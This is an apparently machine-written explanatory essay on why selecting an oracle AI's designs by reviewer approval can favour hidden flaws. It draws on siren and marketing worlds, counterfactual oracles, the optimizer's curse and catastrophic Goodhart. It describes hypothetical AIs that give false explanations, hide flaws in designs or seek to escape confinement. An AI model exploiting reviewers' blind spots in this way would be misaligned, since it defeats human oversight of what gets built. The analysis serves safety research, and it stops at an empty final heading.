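# Hidden flaws in oracle designs selected for reviewer approval

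## What does it mean to select an oracle's designs by approval?

An oracle AI answers questions and takes no other action. The idea appeals to people who worry about very capable machines because it seems to offer the machine's knowledge without the risk of letting it act. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and found serious difficulties even with this restriction. An oracle's answer can be a forecast, a proof, or a design for something such as a drug or another AI. Since the oracle cannot build what it designs, a design has effects only after people accept and build it, so their approval looks like a natural safeguard.

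One argument is that this safeguard has a systematic weakness. When reviewers accept some designs and reject others, they select only on what they notice, so a design with a flaw they miss can still be accepted. According to this argument, if the selection is strong, the accepted designs will tend to be the ones whose flaws reviewers cannot see, even if the oracle gains nothing from what people build.

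Suppose a laboratory asks its oracle to specify a successor, a more capable AI. The specification covers how to build the successor, what data and objective to train it on, and what limits to place on it. A panel of engineers reads each proposal, runs tests and analysis tools on it, and accepts or rejects it. The laboratory builds only what the panel accepts. "Reviewers" here means the panel together with its tools and procedure, so improving a tool improves the reviewers even if the people stay the same.

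Developers may well want to make this request. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a conversation and emails on AI risk, the programmer Jaan Tallinn suggested that a developer who gave no thought to safety would find no easier gain than asking a powerful question-answering AI how to improve its own source code. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected the owner to ask for medicines or weapons first. He also questioned how anyone would tell the program which changes to its code count as improvements. The laboratory has no formula for a sound successor, so it uses the panel's approval as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for soundness.

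### An oracle with no stake in the result

A stake is anything an oracle would gain or lose, by its own objective, from what people build on its answer. For example, an oracle whose objective rewards it for the computing power it controls would benefit from specifying a successor that hands its computers over to the oracle, and from wording the specification so that the panel overlooks the handover. The argument about approval excludes such cases.

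An oracle can have a stake in what happens without anyone intending it to. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true. If it has enough freedom in how it words its answers, it may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed the worst case, in which the oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping confinement, and looked for ways to remove the oracle's stake.

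In one design, the counterfactual oracle, the operators hide the answer from everyone on rare, randomly chosen occasions. An automated system then waits for the event in question, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. On every other occasion, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone sees what it wrote. The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 if the operators hid the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to forecast, o is the forecast, and S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot increase its reward by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains in causal terms that the oracle has no incentive to influence the world because the actual state of the world does not influence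 its reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the outcome. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the published ones, as expected of a system that predicts what would happen without its influence. This is a toy problem, but it shows how engineers can build "no stake" into a training set-up.

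This scheme works badly for designs because the automated system has to find out how good the answer was. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if somebody actually tries the treatment on the hidden occasions. For a successor AI, the equivalent would be to build it and see, but the laboratory wants the panel's judgement on whether to build it. If the laboratory rewards its oracle for designs at all, it will probably have to base the reward on the panel's verdict.

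A disinterested oracle has no stake in what happens to its designs after the panel has judged them. The laboratory can aim for this by ending each episode at the verdict, so that the oracle earns the same reward for an accepted design whether or not it is built. A disinterested oracle may still have every incentive to win the panel's approval. Training may not give a system the objective that its reward describes, but the argument assumes that it does.

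### Five routes by which approval selects

The panel's judgement can influence which successor the laboratory builds in at least five ways.

| Route | What the laboratory does | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Adjusts the oracle towards designs that the panel rated highly | The oracle itself |
| Discarding rejected designs | Takes proposals one at a time and drops those that fail | Which design survives |
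| Best-of-n | Has the oracle write n proposals and keeps the one with the highest score | Which design survives |
| Asking again after a rejection | Repeats the question, often with the panel's objections added | The question, and so the next design |
| Choosing a version | Compares several versions of the oracle and keeps the one whose designs pass most often | Which oracle stays in use |

Training on ratings is the obvious example of selection by approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. The resulting change in the model persists for every later question.

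None of the other four requires any training on approval. Suppose the laboratory trained its oracle only on forecasts that nobody read, then froze it so that nothing the panel does can alter it. The oracle's proposals will still vary if it draws its answers partly at random. If one in twenty would satisfy the panel and the panel discards the rest, it will read an average of twenty proposals to find one it accepts, and that one will be unusual for the oracle. Best-of-n does much the same by selecting from a batch of n proposals, and the size of the shift for a given n can be calculated.

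People may not think of asking again as selection because it is so ordinary. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes a Google Maps user who dislikes a route, changes some parameters and considers a different one. A panel does the same when it sends a specification back with objections, but its objections also reveal what it looks for. The next draft may repair the weakness, or the weakness may still be there but no longer visible.

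Choosing between versions of an oracle can select for approval even if no ratings enter its training. Suppose the laboratory makes four oracles that differ only in their random starting values and keeps the one whose specifications the panel accepts most often. This changes none of the oracles, but the laboratory has still selected one for its success with the panel. If the engineers then make four variations on that oracle and choose again, the process starts to work like selective breeding.

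In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched a program that runs through every possible action, predicts each outcome, scores it by a function made from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score. Approval enters only after the search, when the user reads the report, adds constraints and runs the search again.

Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours designs with higher approval, and the effects of the different routes compound. A laboratory that tries four versions, takes ten proposals from each and goes through three rounds of objections has put 120 proposals before the panel, though it may underestimate the selection involved because it remembers the process as one careful review.

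### Visible and hidden flaws

A flaw is visible if the reviewers' procedure would probably find it before approval, and hidden if the procedure would probably miss it, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. For example, suppose reviewers skim the code of a calendar program and test it on every date in the next ten years. If the program crashes on 29 February 2028, the flaw is visible because the tests expose it. If the program treats every fourth year as a leap year, the flaw is hidden from these reviewers because the program passes all their tests and goes wrong only in 2100, which has no 29 February. Adding a test for the year 2100 would make this flaw visible without any change to the program.

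Stricter procedures have hidden flaws too. Karnofsky quotes a comment by Wei Dai on cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and later discover an error in the proof or a faulty formal definition of security behind it. A reviewer who checks every step of a proof will not catch a faulty definition, because the steps are all correct.

People usually find and repair hidden software flaws through use, but they may not get that chance with a powerful AI. Tallinn described a sudden leap to very capable AI as a transition that people could neither correct nor reverse. Karnofsky held that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. He estimated a more than 90% chance that switching on a powerful AI would lead to disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute,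 the AI-risk organisation that Karnofsky was criticising, rejected the figure. He replied that the difficulties were deep but finite in number, and asked how anyone could know in advance what all those checkers would miss. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his number, and it carries little weight as an estimate.

Skipping a cautious trial can let more flaws through even if reviewers are as skilled as before. Suppose review catches nine in ten serious flaws, and a trial would catch nine in ten of the rest. One serious flaw in a hundred would get through both, but one in ten would get through review alone.

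The laboratory could test the successor without running it at full power, by building a small version or using a simulation, and Karnofsky expected a question-answering AI to make safe experiments easier. Such tests are part of the reviewers' procedure, so any flaw they would expose counts as visible. The flaws that stay hidden are those that appear only at full power, such as Karnofsky's example of an error in the AI's model of the world that emerges only after the AI has substantially changed its environment.

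### The 2012 exchange on "tool AI"

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much people gain by inspecting a machine's plans before acting on them. Karnofsky distinguished an agent, which calculates the best action and performs it, from a tool, which calculates the best action and displays it for a person to "consider, use and export or discard". He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But he thought a program with no aims would have no reason to trick its user, so he expected the display to show the machine's reasoning and predictions transparently. He suggested using such a tool to work out how to build a safe agent, which is close to what the laboratory asks of its oracle.

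Yudkowsky answered that people often cannot check what the display shows them. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as claimed. He also thought it was not enough to demand understandable plans, because a program that chooses among explanations must use some standard. If that standard is the quality of the outcome rather than the accuracy of the reader's understanding, the program may give a false explanation because acting on it leads to an outcome that scores well.

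In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky pointed out that developers of ordinary software have repeatedly built interfaces that help people understand machines whose workings differ from human thinking. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it made the predictions it did. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good tools for working this out.

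One can grant most of Karnofsky's premise that a disinterested oracle has no motive to mislead anyone about its designs. Yudkowsky's protein is still a problem, because the reader can't check it whatever the oracle's motives are. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk, but had since changed his view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

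## Why would approval favour flaws that reviewers miss?

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes a hypothetical case in which human approval offers very little protection. A superintelligent AI has evil aims but can only answer requests. People ask it to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing that world about, and they get whichever world they approve. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

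Armstrong calls the AI's best choice a siren world, which people find irresistible but which hides terrible things. Its suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will ever reach. The world might look complicated and wrong at first, but hint at something deeper. A viewer who follows the hint finds patterns, seems to learn what makes a life worthwhile, and sees every doubt resolved in the world's favour.

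Flaws can pass review because people can inspect only a small part of what they are approving. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything they bring to the task: their values, how they follow up first impressions, the measures they use to summarise data, and any clever scheme for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a universe, so a universe can satisfy them and still contain a great deal of misery.

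A specification for a successor AI is much smaller than a universe, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the panel makes 1,000 yes-or-no observations in total, and a specification is a file of a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible files and at most 2^1,000 possible sets of observations, so an average of at least 2^999,000 files share each set, and the panel cannot tell those files apart. 1,000 observations can therefore pin down only a small part of a large design. Most of the possible files are gibberish, however, and we cannot tell from this count how many of the rest are flawed.

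### Why the argument does not need a hostile designer

Armstrong's argument applies even to a disinterested oracle, which has no reason to hide anything. He used an evil AI only to show that siren worlds exist, meaning worlds that look good but hide flaws. If a hostile designer could construct one, it is among the possible worlds, and a search through all of them would eventually reach it. It would impress the people inspecting it as much as if someone had built it to deceive them.

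Armstrong allowed that siren worlds, which are bad by design and hide it, may be rare. A siren world needs both the misery and the machinery to conceal it, while a good world needs neither, so good worlds might make up most of those that pass inspection. But ranking worlds by how well they satisfy the inspectors creates a problem even without siren worlds. It puts the most impressive worlds at the top, and Armstrong calls these marketing worlds. They are selected only for looking good, and anything bad in them is a side effect.

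One commenter thought nobody could search all possible worlds, but reached a similar conclusion. In practice, the commenter argued, people would program an AI to produce the world it expects them to rate highest. The AI would spend too much effort on appearances and might include something dark because the appearance depended on it, though it would not set out to hide anything dark. Armstrong replied that this was a marketing world, and told another commenter that a neutral oracle would also produce one if it maximised.

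If a laboratory trains an oracle on its panel's verdicts, the oracle might learn to write specifications full of things that engineers like to see, such as a familiar architecture, a long list of passed tests and a tidy reason for every choice. These specifications could also be sound, but this training rewards soundness only as far as the panel can detect it.

Another commenter compared marketing worlds to overfitting, in which a model fits the random noise in its data. Armstrong thought the comparison was close but not exact, because the search targets a world that people will approve, when they wanted a good one. He also described the problem as a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

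### What happens when reviewers add a check

Armstrong concluded that changing the inspection criteria would change which worlds ranked highest, but that the highest-ranked worlds would always be marketing worlds. If people filter worlds with a summary score, then run automated checks, then look briefly at the winner, the search will find a world that scores well, passes the checks and appeals to the person who looks. A commenter suggested that the AI should submit its worlds in an open format, so that people or other AIs could examine the inhabitants and find out whether they were really free. On Armstrong's account, this examination would be one more inspection criterion.

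The conclusion is too strong as it stands. Armstrong is right that some bad designs can always satisfy an imperfect set of checks, but that doesn't mean the search will select them. A check that detects a real defect removes the designs that have it, which leaves fewer hidden flaws for the search to find.

Paul Christiano, whose proposal to define good outcomes through a hypothetical process had helped inspire the post, asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would require people to have essentially solved the problem of specifying their values. Christiano replied that neither the search nor the evaluation in his proposal presupposed an AI. Armstrong's assumption is reasonable in the laboratory's case, because the laboratory consults the oracle for a successor its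 engineers cannot design as well themselves. They may still be able to judge designs they could not have written.

### The objection that good things go together

Several commenters objected that Armstrong had assumed a trade-off between looking good and being good. One argued that the things people value tend to come together. If someone asks an AI to design a car for speed, efficiency and durability but forgets to mention aerodynamics, the AI will not produce a car shaped like a brick, because such a car would be slow and inefficient. A sufficiently advanced AI might find a way to make a brick go fast, but that would take more work than making a normal car. (Another commenter pointed out that the AI could start by removing the air.)

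Armstrong replied that resources are finite. Many worlds may have plenty of both what people asked for and what they forgot to mention, but the world with the most of what they asked for probably isn't one of them. For example, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. When the commenter suggested that a world with little abortion would also have little poverty and disease, Armstrong answered that the AI would produce a world where no one conceives, or possibly one with no humans.

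Armstrong also imagined two superintelligences competing to impress an outside inspector. One looks after happy people who make their own choices. The other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything, and the inspector cannot see the strings. Armstrong expected the second to score higher because it has more control over what the inspector sees.

Sound designs that look good are a subset of all designs that look good, so the most impressive design overall is at least as impressive as the most impressive sound one. It is more impressive only if something that raises approval is incompatible with soundness. The puppets meet this condition because they look happier than free people but are not happy, whereas no buyer who tests the brick-shaped car's speed will prefer it. Whether a successor's specification is more like the puppets or the car depends on what the panel looks for.

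Another commenter described a gap in Armstrong's reasoning. The best-looking world may not be the best one, but this does not mean it is bad. If how good a world looks is unrelated to how good it is among the acceptable worlds, choosing the best-looking one is on average no better or worse than choosing at random. If how good a world looks is people's best available estimate of how good it is, the best-looking world is still their best bet. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he had given separate reasons to expect marketing worlds to be bad, mainly that effort put into making a world look good is taken away from making it good.

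The commenters also proposed measuring the problem by giving an AI only half of the requirements and counting how often its answers meet the other half. If good qualities tend to occur together, most of the answers should meet both halves.

### Three claims about approved designs

The argument about an oracle's designs combines three claims that need different assumptions:

- Among approved designs, the remaining flaws are mostly hidden.
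- Filtering cannot improve the ratio of sound designs to designs with hidden flaws if reviewers approve both equally often.
- Repeated selection increases the proportion of hidden flaws if reviewers approve designs with hidden flaws even slightly more often than sound ones.

The claims about remaining flaws and filtering are compatible with review doing a lot of good. Only the claim about repeated selection implies that approval can make the oracle's designs worse.

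Suppose the laboratory's oracle produces 10,000 designs. In its base distribution, the mix of designs it produces before any selection, 10% are sound, 85% have visible flaws and 5% have only hidden flaws. The panel approves 90% of the sound designs, 5% of the visibly flawed ones and 90% of those with only hidden flaws. That makes 900 sound designs, 425 with visible flaws and 450 with only hidden flaws, a total of 1,775. A second panel with the same approval rates then reviews these 1,775 designs, independently of the first panel's verdicts.

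| Stage | Sound | Visibly flawed | Hidden flaws | Hidden share of all flawed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 10% | 85% | 5% | 6% |
| After one review | 51% | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| After two reviews | 66% | 2% | 33% | 95% |

The first review is very useful, raising the chance that a randomly picked design is sound from 10% in the oracle's output to 51% in the approved pile. But it also raises the share of flawed designs whose flaws are hidden, from 6% to 51%. This happens because the panel removes most of the other flawed designs, not because anyone has hidden flaws or the oracle has changed.

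Hidden flaws become the majority only because the panel is strict enough. Before review, visible flaws outnumber hidden ones by 17 to 1, but the panel approves hidden flaws 18 times as often, so hidden flaws slightly outnumber visible ones after review. If the panel approved 10% of the visibly flawed designs instead of 5%, about two thirds of the remaining flaws would still be visible. Finding that the remaining flaws are mostly hidden is therefore a sign of good review as much as a warning. It matters mainly to people who find no flaw in an approved design and treat this as further evidence that it has none. If they look in the same way as the panel did, they will mostly miss the same things.

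The second review removes nearly all the visible flaws that got through the first, but it leaves two sound designs for every one with hidden flaws, the same ratio as before any review. Further reviews of the same kind would bring the proportion of sound designs closer to two thirds but never above it. In practice, the second panel would probably remove fewer flawed designs than this, because panels that use the same procedure tend to be fooled by the same designs.

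The highest chance of a sound design that such reviews can achieve depends entirely on the ratio of sound designs to designs with hidden flaws among those the oracle writes. One commenter worried that worlds run by an AI with slightly botched values would look like siren or marketing worlds, and would outnumber good worlds because an AI's values are easier to botch than to get right. The same could be true of specifications. If the oracle wrote five designs with hidden flaws for every sound one, no number of reviews that miss those flaws could raise the chance of a sound design above 17%.

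A different kind of check can increase the highest proportion of sound designs that repeated review can reach. Suppose the panel adds a test that exposes three fifths of the designs with hidden flaws. Only 2% of the oracle's designs then still have hidden flaws, and sound designs outnumber these by 5 to 1. Repeated review can now bring the proportion of sound designs among those approved close to 83%, which the old procedure could not reach however many times it was repeated.

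### Repeated selection with unequal approval

The result changes if approval affects which designs the oracle writes next. Suppose the laboratory trains the oracle to imitate its approved designs, asks for a new batch, has the panel review that batch, and trains the oracle again. If the training works perfectly, each kind of design changes its share in proportion to its approval rate:

new share = old share × approval rate ÷ average approval rate

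Dividing by the average only makes the shares add up to 100%, so it cancels out when comparing two kinds of design. If h and s are the initial shares of hidden-flaw and sound designs, and a_h and a_s are their approval rates, then after n rounds the ratio of hidden-flaw designs to sound ones is

(h ÷ s) × (a_h ÷ a_s)^n

When the approval rates are equal, the second factor is always 1 and the ratio stays the same, but a small advantage in approval rate compounds over the rounds. The next table starts from the same base distribution, with 50 hidden-flaw designs for every 100 sound ones, and keeps the approval rate for sound designs at 90%. It omits visibly flawed designs, which almost disappear within a few rounds.

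| Approval rate for hidden-flaw designs | At the start | After 1 round | After 13 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 53 | 101 | 746 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 85% | 50 | 47 | 24 | 3 |

At 95%, hidden-flaw designs overtake sound ones after 13 rounds and outnumber them by about 7 to 1 after 50, but at 85% they nearly disappear. The panel differs only slightly between the two cases, and its results after a single round would look almost the same.

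The laboratory would struggle to find out which case it was in. To tell a 90% approval rate from a 95% one with a conventional statistical test (5% significance and 80% power), it would need about 435 designs of each kind. It would also have to know which designs had hidden flaws, and its own review procedure cannot identify them.

An extra check delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. If the panel uses the test that exposes three fifths of the hidden flaws, and still approves designs with the remaining flaws 95% of the time, hidden-flaw designs overtake sound ones after 30 rounds instead of 13. This supports part of Armstrong's point about added checks. The check helps, but continued selection gradually reduces its benefit as long as the flawed designs that pass have an advantage over sound ones.

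The calculation assumes fixed approval rates, but an oracle in training may learn to write hidden-flaw designs, or sound designs, that the panel approves more often than its early ones. It also assumes that the panel only approves or rejects each design. If the panel instead ranks designs and keeps the best, as in best-of-n, a rare kind of design can win without many rounds of training, provided that it scores highest and the batch is large enough to contain one. Armstrong had this in mind when he told a commenter that siren worlds are a threat because they score so high, even though they are rare. As remedies, he proposed accepting any world that is good enough or searching fewer worlds.

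### Do reviewers prefer sound designs or hidden flaws?

Whether selection makes designs worse depends on whether the panel approves designs with hidden flaws more often than sound ones. By definition, the panel usually misses a hidden flaw, so the flaw itself rarely affects the verdict. Any advantage must come from something that accompanies the flaw, such as a lower price or a simpler explanation. The panel will sometimes notice the flaw, which offsets that advantage.

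Let b be the proportional gain in approval from the features that accompany a hidden flaw, and d the chance that the panel catches the flaw and rejects the design. Designs with hidden flaws become more common relative to sound ones if (1 + b) × (1 − d) is greater than 1, which for small values means roughly that b is greater than d. For example, if the panel catches 5% of hidden flaws, the accompanying features must raise approval by more than about 5.3% to compensate.

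The advantage of hidden-flaw designs is also limited, because no approval rate can exceed 100%. If the panel approves 90% of sound designs, the ratio of hidden-flaw designs to sound ones can grow by at most 11% per round. If it approves only 30%, hidden-flaw designs could be more than three times as likely to pass as sound ones. A panel that rejects many sound designs therefore leaves far more room for hidden flaws to spread, even if its engineers consider themselves cautious.

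Approval may favour hidden flaws partly because sound designs come with caveats and costs. Suppose a successor needs an expensive stage of training to prevent a failure that would appear only at full power. A sound specification includes this stage, with warnings that it will slow the project down and that nobody knows exactly how well it works. A flawed specification omits both the stage and the warnings. The two successors do equally well on the panel's small-scale tests, but the flawed one is cheaper and simpler, so an engineer who does not know about the failure has good reasons to prefer it. The oracle need not know about the failure either, since the panel would choose the cheaper design even if the omission were an accident.

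A commenter on Armstrong's post gave another reason. The closer a world is to perfect, the harder it is to find a real improvement, but exploiting a human bias remains about as difficult as before. Once all the candidates look very good, the easiest way to make one look even better may be to exploit an error in the inspector's judgement. The commenter added that the best-looking world might still be very good. For the laboratory, the danger would be greatest late in the process, when the panel has rejected the obvious failures and is choosing between polished specifications.

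Soundness, however, helps a design withstand questions. The parts of a sound specification fit together, so an answer about any part will agree with the rest. Every question about a flawed specification carries some risk of exposing the flaw. Suppose the panel asks 50 questions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of exposing it. The panel still misses the flaw 95% of the time, but the approval rate falls from 90% to about 86%. That is close to the case in which hidden-flaw designs nearly vanish. Questions are less effective if the panel asks the same ones in every round, because training on its verdicts favours designs that happen to have good answers to them.

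The commenter's car example suggests another reason to expect sound designs to do better. If the panel tests a successor on difficult tasks, being good at them is a good way to pass, and some of what makes the successor good at them may also make it safe. This argument is more plausible for a flaw that affects ordinary performance, such as a poor understanding of instructions, than for one that matters only in situations the panel cannot create. Concealing a flaw may also have drawbacks, as it does in a siren world, and a disinterested oracle gains nothing by accepting them unless concealment increases approval.

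Whether approval favours hidden flaws could depend on how the panel's engineers respond to admitted weaknesses. If they treat an admitted weakness as a reason to reject a specification, designs that mention none have an advantage. If they treat it as a sign of careful work and ask harder questions about designs that seem to have no weaknesses, the same oracle could shift towards designs that admit them.

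## When does selection make designs worse, and not just less good than they look?

An approved design can disappoint the laboratory and still be a good choice. Suppose the panel scores each specification, and the laboratory builds from the highest-scoring one. That score is probably too high, because a specification is more likely to win if the panel has overrated it. But the winner may still be much better than a specification picked at random, so disappointment alone does not show that selection does harm.

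### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because the company is more likely to choose an option it has overestimated.

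Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest estimate means choosing the largest of three random draws, which averages 0.85. The company expects 0.85 and gets 0, so its average disappointment is 0.85. More options mean more chances of a large error:

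| Number of options | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler stopped at 10 options, and the last two rows extend their calculation.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative, whatever the options are worth. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

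The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake made the disappointment look too small, and they later published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When Δ is 1, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 (originally 0.22), and the company chooses the best option 73% of the time. When Δ is 2, the corrected average is 0.21 (originally 0.05), and the company chooses the best option 92% of the time.

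Errors that all the options share do not cause the curse. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company chooses it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high or too low equally often, so it is right on average. A panel that overrates every specification equally will be disappointed, but its mistake does not change which specification wins. Only errors that differ between specifications can do that, such as a flaw that the panel misses in one of them.

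### Can the laboratory correct the scores?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence. The company starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are worth, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimate. If values and errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × value variance ÷ (value variance + error variance)

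This lowers high estimates, especially the least reliable ones. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, their order stays the same, so the company makes the same choice but expects less from it. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 blog post, that the mistake in such cases is the optimistic estimate, not the decision.

The correction matters more when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines five actions that each gain $10 and five that each lose $20. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The action with the highest estimate is a bad one about 90% of the time, so choosing it loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random loses $5. Every estimate is unbiased, but selection still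 makes the result worse because the bad actions are also the hardest to evaluate.

The Bayesian remedy works well here if the prior is right. The ten actions are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. Someone who knew this, and knew how unreliable each estimate was, would reduce an estimate of $100 for one of the bad actions to about −$3. They would almost always choose a good action.

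Yudkowsky objects that the remedy assumes the prior and the reliability estimates are accurate. If they contain a large mistake, a search through very many options will tend to find the ones that benefit from it. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post explaining the remedy, raised a similar worry that the corrected estimates are just another set of estimates with the same problem.

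The harm depends on the size of the mistake. Someone who thinks the unreliable estimates have a standard deviation of $50 instead of $100 would choose a bad action only about 7% of the time, still far less than 90%. If they think it is $30, they would choose a bad action 58% of the time. A rough correction is therefore useful, but the laboratory needs some idea of where its panel's judgement is poor. This is hard to know for hidden flaws, because the panel usually doesn't notice what it missed.

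### Noise alone does not make selection harmful

Let V be how good a specification really is, U the panel's score and e the panel's error, so that

U = V + e

Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a poor panel, since half of the variation in its scores is error. If the laboratory chooses the highest-scoring of 100 specifications, the winner's score averages about 3.5, but its true value averages only about 1.8.

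The laboratory should be disappointed, but it has still done well. A random specification is worth 0 on average, and even a perfect panel would only have found one worth 2.5. The chosen specification has about a 1% chance of being worse than average, compared with 50% for a random one.

Arbital credits this kind of counterexample to the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, who also used independent normal values and errors in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. He noted that taking the highest score is still the best anyone can do without observing V directly.

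Garrabrant's case has most of the features that the argument about hidden flaws describes: the panel makes large mistakes, the laboratory selects strongly, and the winner owes much of its score to the panel's errors. Yet more selection keeps improving the result, which is a problem for the argument. The winner among 1,000 specifications has a true value of about 2.3. A worse panel slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error variance were nine times the value variance, the winner among 100 would still have a true value of about 0.8.

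Showing that approval selects for worse designs therefore requires evidence that the panel's errors differ from this kind of noise. The errors might be larger for bad designs, be more prone to extremes than true value is, or come from features that leave fewer resources for soundness.

### Errors that are larger for flawed designs

Suppose half of the oracle's specifications are sound and half have hidden flaws. The scores of sound ones average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of flawed ones average only 0, but have a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because the flawed designs are more unusual and the panel finds them harder to judge. All the scores follow normal distributions. The laboratory accepts every specification that reaches a minimum score:

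| Minimum score | Share of accepted specifications that are sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 15% |
| 6 | 1% |

Moderate selection helps because sound specifications score higher on average, but strong selection does harm because very high scores are more common among flawed ones. If the laboratory requires a score of 6, it would do far better to choose at random. This is true even though the scores of both sound and flawed specifications follow the same well-behaved type of distribution as in Garrabrant's case.

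*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a similar result for best-of-n on problems that have right and wrong answers. With normally distributed scores, increasing n first helps and then hurts if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

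n = exp[(difference in average scores)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With the numbers above, the formula puts the crossover at a batch size of about 7. If the flawed designs' scores had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, the crossover would be at about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, and it puts the crossover too early when batches are small. Even so, a modest difference in how much scores vary can decide whether picking the best of 1,000 is sensible or reckless. If the scores of flawed designs vary no more than those of sound ones, the problem never appears.

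### Errors with heavier tails than true value

Selection can also fail because the panel occasionally makes enormous mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Financial returns are a common example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme.

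*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two opposite results about what happens if people accept only options whose score U = V + e exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit.

- **True value falls back to its original average** if V and e are independent, V has a finite mean, and e has a sufficiently heavy tail. Precisely, e must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of V must be so much lighter that Pr(V > t) ÷ Pr(e > t) shrinks to zero even after multiplying it by t^p, for some p greater than 1.
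- **True value grows without limit** if V and e are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of e is light enough that Pr(e > t + 1) ÷ Pr(e > t) goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues call the first result catastrophic Goodhart, although the accepted options are no better or worse than random ones. It would still be dangerous for the laboratory to mistake an extremely high score for evidence that an average specification was safe to build.

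Even light-tailed errors can defeat selection if they depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a standard normal variable. The panel judges very good and very bad designs perfectly, but for designs with V between −1 and 1 its error has a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every value of V. As the threshold rises, almost all the accepted designs are mediocre ones with lucky errors, because excellent designs get no such help. Their average value therefore stops improving. (Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it is actually 1, because designs near the top of the mediocre range need less luck to pass.)

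### Unseen qualities that compete for resources

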